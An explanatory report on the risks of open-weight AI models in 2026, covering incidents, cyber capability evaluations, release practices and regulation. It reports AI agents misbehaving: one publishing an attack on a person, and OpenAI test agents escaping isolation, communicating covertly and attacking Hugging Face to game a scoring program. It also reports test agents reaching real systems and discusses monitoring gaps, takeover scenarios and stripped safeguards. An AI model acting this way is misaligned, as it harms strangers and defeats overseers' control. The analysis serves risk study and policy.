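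The operator says the agent picked Shambaugh as a target, wrote about 1,100 words against him and published them, and that the operator neither ordered the post nor read it first. The only evidence for this is the word of the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their own part, but Shambaugh believes it. If it is true, the agent carried out the attack on its own after a person gave it an aggressive character, a website and an order not to ask. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

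Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh argued in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it made little difference whether a person had ordered the post, since harassment had become easy and untraceable either way. That is right from the victim's point of view, but the distinction matters more for prevention. An operator who wanted the attack would ignore a warning, while a careless one might have read the draft if the software had required it.

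The damage also spread beyond the blog. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

The case also exposes a weakness in the monitoring of hosted models. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A company that sees only a few of an agent's exchanges is much less likely to notice a harmful pattern.

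### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious accident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, a company with a large safety staff. In July, it was measuring how good its models were at computer attacks, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it applies to its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

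The agents found previously unknown flaws in shared software, which they used to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alarm went off.

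OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The outside investigators found that they had attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

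OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to cheating, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some withdrew, but more than 90% of those active at its height quickly joined in.

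The investigators are independent of OpenAI and took no payment, but they had only six days on its premises. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### What if nobody is watching?

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compares this attack with incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It identifies three conditions common to all of them: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and the agents could reach the internet. These conditions are unusual or result from a mistake at a laboratory, but they are normal for someone running an open-weight model at home.

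OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the harness result holds for other models, users of an open-weight model could get much of the same protection by copying a well-designed harness, but they could not easily replicate a team that responds to alerts at night. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

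A hobbyist would still be unlikely to repeat the attack by accident. OpenAI had told its agents to break into software, and most people will not ask for that. The attack also combined the work of hundreds of agents with very large computing budgets. A company that runs hundreds of agents and has no safety staff is more worrying. It could easily set an impossible task without knowing it, such as recovering a file that no longer exists. A persistent model might then search in places it isn't authorized to access.

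IST also reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. In one incident, software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. If a million people each gave an agent one task a day, the same rate would produce more than 40 such incidents daily. The rate for ordinary tasks is probably far lower, because the tests were hacking exercises and Claude had wrongly been told it had no internet access.

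Open models also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's staff used them to reconstruct what the agents had done.

### From local damage to catastrophe

Ordinary accidents do not add up to a catastrophe, even in large numbers. If 10 million people use agents and one in 1,000 has an accident each year that costs $5,000, the total is $50 million a year. The total would reach $100 billion only if every user lost $10,000. An accidental catastrophe therefore requires one mistake with enormous consequences, a fault that hits most users at once, or damage that spreads by itself.

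None of the accidents of 2026 resembles the fusion generator scenario, which depends on a model that can invent something human experts could not. The invention must also have a hidden danger and need only materials that are easy to get.

A shared fault is easier to imagine, since millions of people rely on the same few models and harnesses. A bad update could make many agents lose their owners' instructions at once, the way Yue's agent did. If the agents then deleted e-mails, most people would recover them from a backup. The result could be much worse if the agents were running payments or hospital systems, so the risk depends partly on what institutions let agents control. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks, partly out of fear that it would delete data.

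The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that damage can spread. One agent's request for help drew in hundreds of others, and the harm crossed from one company to another without any person directing it. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. IST's rating is more moderate, at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Like Kokotajlo, Cotra places the greatest danger inside AI companies, where agents might hide on the company's own computers and draw in each new model as it arrives. This could happen without any involvement from an ordinary user.

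The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It is now well established that agents can harm strangers in ways nobody ordered, and that a written instruction is a weak safeguard. There is much less evidence that an ordinary user could cause a catastrophe this way. In every case described here, people could still stop the software or cut off its access, and the losses were e-mails, a reputation, private data and weeks of repair work. An agent that kept running on other people's machines after its owner had tried to shut it down would be much stronger evidence that an ordinary user could start something nobody can stop.

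## How much does one more release add, and how long is there to prepare?

The danger of a new open-weight model depends on what people could already do without it. If Wikipedia explains how a virus spreads, a model that gives the same explanation adds almost nothing. A model that finds unknown flaws in banking software could add a lot, unless thousands of people already have one like it. Developers use this comparison with what is already available to justify releases, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Defenders also need it to work out how long they have before an ability that exists only in hosted models is free to download.

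### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. They compare these models with hosted ones as well as with older technology such as web search, and they count only deliberate misuse. For e-mails that trick people into revealing their passwords, the steps might look like this:

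1. Name the threat and the people behind it, such as a small gang that sends e-mails in bulk.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Gangs already write these e-mails without AI.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make things worse despite those defences. Better wording matters little if the filters still catch the e-mails.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to anything new, perhaps with AI filters of their own.
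6. State the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The dangers might still be real, but those six studies had not shown that open-weight models increased them. In their own preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight models had made much easier to produce. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

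That second judgement is now out of date. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, and defenders have better access only while open-weight models are less capable than hosted ones.

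Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not compare benefits with risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

### The case for open release

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from experiments that need a model's weights, including studies of how easily refusals can be removed. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute uses open weights in some of its safety research. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, so other scientists cannot repeat earlier experiments on them. Some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, also requires the training data.

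Open weights also give people privacy, which a hospital or law firm may need, and independence. No company can change or withdraw a downloaded copy, so NATO could not have lost one suddenly, which is how it lost Fable 5.

Open weights also affect who holds power over the technology. The developer of a hosted model alone decides what it may say to everybody. With open weights, other people can set different rules or improve the model in a neglected language. Small companies can also build on a model they could not have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more. They doubt that open weights will do much to reduce the power of the few companies that make the chips.

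Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

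Preventing the spread of AI would also be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Model weights are files, which can be copied without any comparable material.

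This is a strong case for having good open-weight models, but a weaker one for any particular release. If a new model adds little danger because similar ones are already public, it usually adds little privacy or independence either, since people could get those from the earlier models. There are exceptions, such as a model that is no better at hacking but much better at Swahili. But a release that gives users a lot they didn't have before will generally give attackers something new too.

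### How small steps add up

A few numbers can illustrate Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of releases that each look harmless beside the last. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic computer attack is 0.1%. A rule permits any release that raises this risk by no more than 10% compared with the models already public. Developers release one model a month, and each goes right up to the limit. After n releases the risk is

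R = 0.1% × 1.1^n

| Releases | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 6 | 0.18% |
| 12 | 0.31% |
| 18 | 0.56% |
| 24 | 0.98% |

In two years the risk grows almost tenfold, and no release breaks the rule.

One remedy is to compare every model with what was public on a fixed date. A rule against more than doubling the risk since that date would stop the eighth release. But a developer could fairly object that the baseline is out of date, and that holding back achieves little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. The rival can say the same, and both will be right that their own release adds almost nothing, even though the two releases together account for the whole increase. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for one developer acting alone but a poor one for a government or an industry that can influence all the releases.

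The example also leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders cut the risk by 10% every month, the risk is multiplied each month by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and after two years it has fallen to about 0.08%. So a series of small steps is dangerous only if public models improve faster than defences do. Defenders get a head start because open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

### How long is the lag?

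In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the general lag at less than a year. In July 2026, AISI published a more detailed estimate for computer attacks, based on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, some that a data analyst could do and others that require more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. The other main test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

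On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, hosted models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag hosted ones by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

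These figures describe only the best open-weight model on each test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work. The estimate is also coarse, because hosted models appear only every few months. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out three months apart, so the estimate changes by three months depending on which of them GLM-5.2 is judged to resemble.

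Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, though overall it was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared a later model, GLM-5.3, with hosted ones.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker using them could afford many more attempts, though extra attempts against a real company would set off more alarms. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for being noticed.

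AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get their best performance. It also warns that the results apply only to cyber ability.

### The best model that will help

For an attacker, the lag depends on what a model will do as well as what it can do. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or sensitive biology. Claude Opus 4.7, which is hosted, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than US models did. The two organisations probably asked different questions, and anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the refusals anyway. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested the released weights, reports strong technical skills, including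 the ability to write custom attack programs.

For someone who cannot jailbreak a hosted model, a weaker model that helps is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Papadatos writes, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." An open-weight model can be months behind on every test and still be the most useful one a criminal can get. Its marginal risk therefore depends partly on how well the hosted models' safeguards work. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An open-weight model of the same ability as those two adds less risk than it would if their safeguards held.

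### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and its hardest goal is to run any code the attacker chooses.

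| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the hardest goal | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work.

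The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers called their assessment preliminary because their type of access to Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the weak ExploitBench results. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the answers of another model, Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would see few examples of that work. This explanation is a guess and relies on an accusation. If it is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to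 open-weight models.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights as planned, then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and released its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports tests in three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted launch came about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after. AISI concludes that the lag "has broadly held".

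The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. In June, Anthropic thought this level of hacking ability too risky to offer the public without special safeguards, and by November anyone could download something close to it. But the comparison covers only attacks on networks, so it does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up at building attacks on browsers, where Kimi K3 was weakest.

### What if the lag holds?

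AISI developed a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through.

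In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models tested had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave them a head start.

The lack of a security team matters a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%). A company whose staff respond quickly to alarms may therefore be much safer than the Zero Energy result suggests, but many companies, schools and town councils have no such staff.

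If the 4-to-7-month lag holds, an open-weight model of similar ability will appear between about April and July 2027, or slightly earlier if we count from the hosted models' release dates. Anyone could then run it without filters or monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

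### Why might the lag change?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. Better chips and better training methods steadily reduce the cost of a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their model, performance p depends on the money invested, i:

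p = f(i)

As technology improves, the same amount of money buys a more capable model. Developers with less money can then reach a level that used to be too expensive, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Developers with the most money can go further than before, which they call the performance effect. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in the most expensive models and then spreads, even if the leaders' advantage never shrinks. Publishing the weights of an expensive model speeds up this spread, because other people no longer have to pay for the training.

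The leaders can extend their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret. US export controls have also limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that this shortage makes open release more attractive to these companies, because other firms then supply the computers that run the model. The controls may therefore keep Chinese models behind while encouraging their developers to give them away.

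The lag could shrink if open-weight developers concentrate on hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A model that learns by practice does not need another model's answers, so filters on hosted models would not hold it back. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though not at building attacks. Epoch AI puts the lag for the same model at 6 to 7 months, which suggests that Z.ai's figures overstate its ability. The lag would also shrink if US companies slowed their releases and Chinese ones did not, or if the leading models neared a point where extra ability made little practical difference.

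Developers can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai did this because of the cyber risk, at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Because a single company's decision can change the lag, defenders should not plan around an exact number of months.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists commit massively harmful attacks, but thinks that trying to keep such models from them indefinitely would fail. She asks readers to imagine a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would end up suspicious of anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is similar because a model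 with abilities that once required a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years.

Toner proposes using the delay to prepare. Her "adaptation buffer" starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. The buffer is therefore longer than the lag:

buffer = warning before the ability appears in a hosted model + lag

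With six months' warning and a five-month lag, defenders would have eleven months. Governments and companies can lengthen this buffer by forecasting better or delaying open releases, and Toner supports both. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* similarly calls for more work on adaptation, to complement restrictions on what models can do.

Toner warns that the buffer could still be too short, and that it might end abruptly if someone made already public models much better at hacking. A new harness could do that overnight. Her argument also applies only to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt in time to AI systems that escape human control.

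People may also stop preparing if warnings keep coming long before the danger does. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known diseases, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. But in the laboratory trial that summer, AI gave beginners no advantage in finishing the core tasks, which meant defenders had more time.

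### Patching software and preparing for disease

A few months is useful in computer security. Engineers can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Defenders who use the best hosted models, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview, can find many flaws before a weaker open-weight model does.

Installing repairs takes much longer than writing them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. Finding flaws faster also makes more work for the people who fix them. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a surge of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, because more people are being drawn into repairing the internet, but he expects the number of flaws to keep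 rising for a long time. A lag of 4 to 7 months may give a bank enough time to install repairs but be too short for a small hospital with old equipment.

Biological defences are slower. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval for emergency use, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Before an attack, defenders would not know which disease to prepare for. Having a better AI model than the attackers would also help them less. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

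SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models in biology too, although nobody seems to have tracked that lag as closely as AISI has tracked the one in hacking. If the lag is five months, a vaccine programme as fast as the Covid-19 one would finish six months after an open-weight model gained a dangerous ability, even if the programme targeted the right disease and started the day a hosted model first showed that ability.

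The defences that Toner lists for biology mostly avoid this problem because they work against many diseases. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Some would take years, but governments can begin before they know which model will be dangerous or which disease an attacker might choose.

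## Who can reduce the danger, and at what point?

No single group controls a model from training to use. The developer decides what to train it on, how to test it and whether to publish the weights. After publication, websites that share models, companies that rent out computers and firms that make DNA can all do more than the developer to reduce the danger. Governments can make rules for any of them, but much of what they have issued so far is voluntary.

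### Decisions before release

A developer has the most options before training starts. It can leave dangerous documents out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, rates this as the safeguard that outsiders currently find hardest to remove. However, filtering does little to limit a model's hacking skills or to stop it from using dangerous information that a user supplies.

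The developer also chooses how large a model to build. Research suggests that the larger a model is, the more dangerous it becomes when its safeguards are removed, compared with when they are in place. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, therefore recommend in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers estimate this difference in advance.

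Once the model exists, the developer can test what outsiders could turn it into. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four kinds of outsider: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled programmers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with about as much money and expertise as the developer. Even a developer worried mainly about amateurs has to test for the strongest attacker, because a professional team can remove the model's safeguards and share the result, which amateurs can then use.

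The results put the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even from stripped and maliciously retrained copies, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

The yellow zone, which covers moderate risks, is the difficult one for open-weight models because the usual precautions, such as identity checks and filters, depend on hosting. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore want developers to set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

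They also make the limit depend on how well society can cope. If software companies repaired flaws faster, a model that belongs in the red zone this year might be acceptable next year. That is sensible, but they refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", when anyone in the world can download the weights. A developer in a country with well-defended hospitals would also be releasing the model to people who attack badly defended hospitals elsewhere. The cautious choice would be to judge a release by the places least able to cope, which would rule out more releases.

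The scheme is voluntary, one of its authors sells the kind of model it covers, and the developer decides which zone applies. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to leaving this decision to developers alone. They point out that within weeks of OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders had to trust the companies on this. Özcan and her co-authors propose common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For the most sensitive uses, some weights might eventually go only to verified users.

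### Staged access

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of staged access. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had found that the model could hack at the level of a national government. In April, Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations and announced Project Glasswing, which the same source describes as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

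The delay gave defenders time to work. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in Firefox that it fixed in one release. The public got a model of this class, with filters, in June. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attacks networks about as well as Mythos 5. The selected organisations therefore had roughly seven months' head start on anyone who needed an open-weight model. Schools, town councils and small hospitals, which usually have the weakest defences, benefited much less from the delay, except where their software came from one of the selected companies.

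Staged release also works for open-weight models until the weights are published, which the developer can't undo. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access over the internet, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A short hosted-only stage may not leave time to act on what testers find. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after offering it as a hosted model. British and American government testers released their preliminary results on the seventh day. If they had found something alarming, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to change its plans.

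### Anthropic's pause

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The same month, OpenAI said it would temporarily stop training its most capable models, citing safety (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

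Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Some critics think slowing down is a mistake, while others think Anthropic is barely slowing down. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), written before the November announcement, the historian Niall Ferguson calls the September proposal a "nonrational decision" taken in a moment of public alarm, and counts the sudden agreement among rival companies as another bad sign. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated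 that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

That estimate covers the delay in training and has little bearing on the pause on releases, which has a different purpose. If Anthropic's filters are too weak for its next model, holding the model back keeps its abilities from criminals for as long as the pause lasts. Ending the pause when the filters improve is also a more useful rule than setting an end date, but Anthropic decides when they are good enough. The pause doesn't affect models Anthropic already sells or those of its competitors. If Chinese developers keep publishing weights at the usual pace, the gap between hosted and open-weight models will shrink.

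### Who can still act once the weights are public?

Four kinds of company can still get in an attacker's way after publication, because none of them needs the developer's cooperation.

| Who can act | What they can stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that share models | Easy downloads of stripped copies | Copies on other sites and private drives |
| Companies that run open-weight models for customers | Misuse by their own customers | People with their own hardware, and customers of less careful companies |
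| Sellers of computing power | Some very large projects | Cheap fine-tuning, and machines that people already own |
| Companies that make DNA | Orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used | Orders placed with companies that don't screen, and all computer attacks |

**Model-sharing sites.** *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone could find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 the following July, which suggests that the site wasn't removing models just for carrying those labels. Hugging Face could delete these models, leave them out of search results or ask downloaders to identify themselves. Any of these measures would inconvenience novelists and researchers as well as criminals, and determined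 people would go elsewhere. But they would still hinder people who want to do harm and have neither the skill to remove a model's safeguards nor the contacts to get such a model privately.

The sites also have trouble enforcing developers' own conditions. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the restriction often disappears when somebody uploads a modified version of the model. Researchers are working on hidden marks in the weights that would show which model a copy came from. People can defeat these marks with some effort, so the marks are more useful for tracing careless offenders afterwards than for preventing an attack.

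**Companies that run open-weight models** can filter requests, monitor accounts and close them, much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. They have the most influence over the largest models, which are generally the most capable and which few people can afford to run at home. But smaller models and cheaper chips will eventually let home computers match any given level of ability, and these companies will then have less control over how it is used.

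**Sellers of computing power.** A company that rents out chips can check who its customers are and see when one rents thousands at once. But it has almost no chance of recognising someone who is removing a model's safety training, because the job is small enough to look like a student's project. Lermen's team did it for less than $200. A customer who runs hundreds of hacking agents for weeks uses far more computing power, but so do many ordinary businesses.

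**DNA companies.** Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on whether the customer used a stripped model, a jailbroken one or a textbook, because even the most permissive model cannot supply a physical sample. Screening will therefore keep its value as models spread and hardware gets cheaper, while the other three measures will lose some of theirs. Bengio and colleagues recommend screening across the global supply chain, and Özcan and colleagues want it to be more rigorous. The leaders of five AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

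A computer attack doesn't require anything like a DNA order, which a supplier could refuse to fill, so the last barrier is the victim's own security.

### What do governments require?

Better technology won't help if companies have little reason to use it. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that developers need stronger incentives and accountability.

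**The US executive order.** On 2 June 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to adopt, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. They must also set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". CAISI, the government's testing centre, has separate agreements with the major AI laboratories that also cover biological and chemical weapons.

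A voluntary review can still be useful. A company may prefer to learn about a problem from government testers rather than from the news. It also has a reason to cooperate, since the suspension of Fable 5 ten days after the order showed that officials could take much harsher action than requesting a review. But a developer that expects bad results can decline to take part. The order's threshold is also based on cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall below it.

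**Export controls.** Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right "chokepoints", the points where a trade passes through only a few parties. Anthropic was a chokepoint for Fable 5 because every user had to go through its servers, and the June directive took effect within hours.

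Export controls can do little about weights that have already been published. US export rules have long excluded software and technology that is freely available to the public, and even without that exclusion, officials could hardly intercept a file that thousands of people have copied. Controls can apply to a model before publication if its developer is American. If the developer is Chinese, the United States can restrict its access to supplies, chiefly advanced chips, which may slow work on its next model but does not affect models it has already released.

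**The House chairs' report.** On 20 November the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives criticised American companies for adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record describes their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs recommend keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. The report has no legal force. Its recommendations might protect American institutions from hidden flaws or dependence on a rival, but they would not stop misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts to use the models. An American model with its safeguards removed would also be as useful to an attacker as an equally capable Chinese model in the same state.

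The binding rules in the **EU's AI Act** have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4's training took. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights, although publishing does exempt developers of smaller models from some paperwork.

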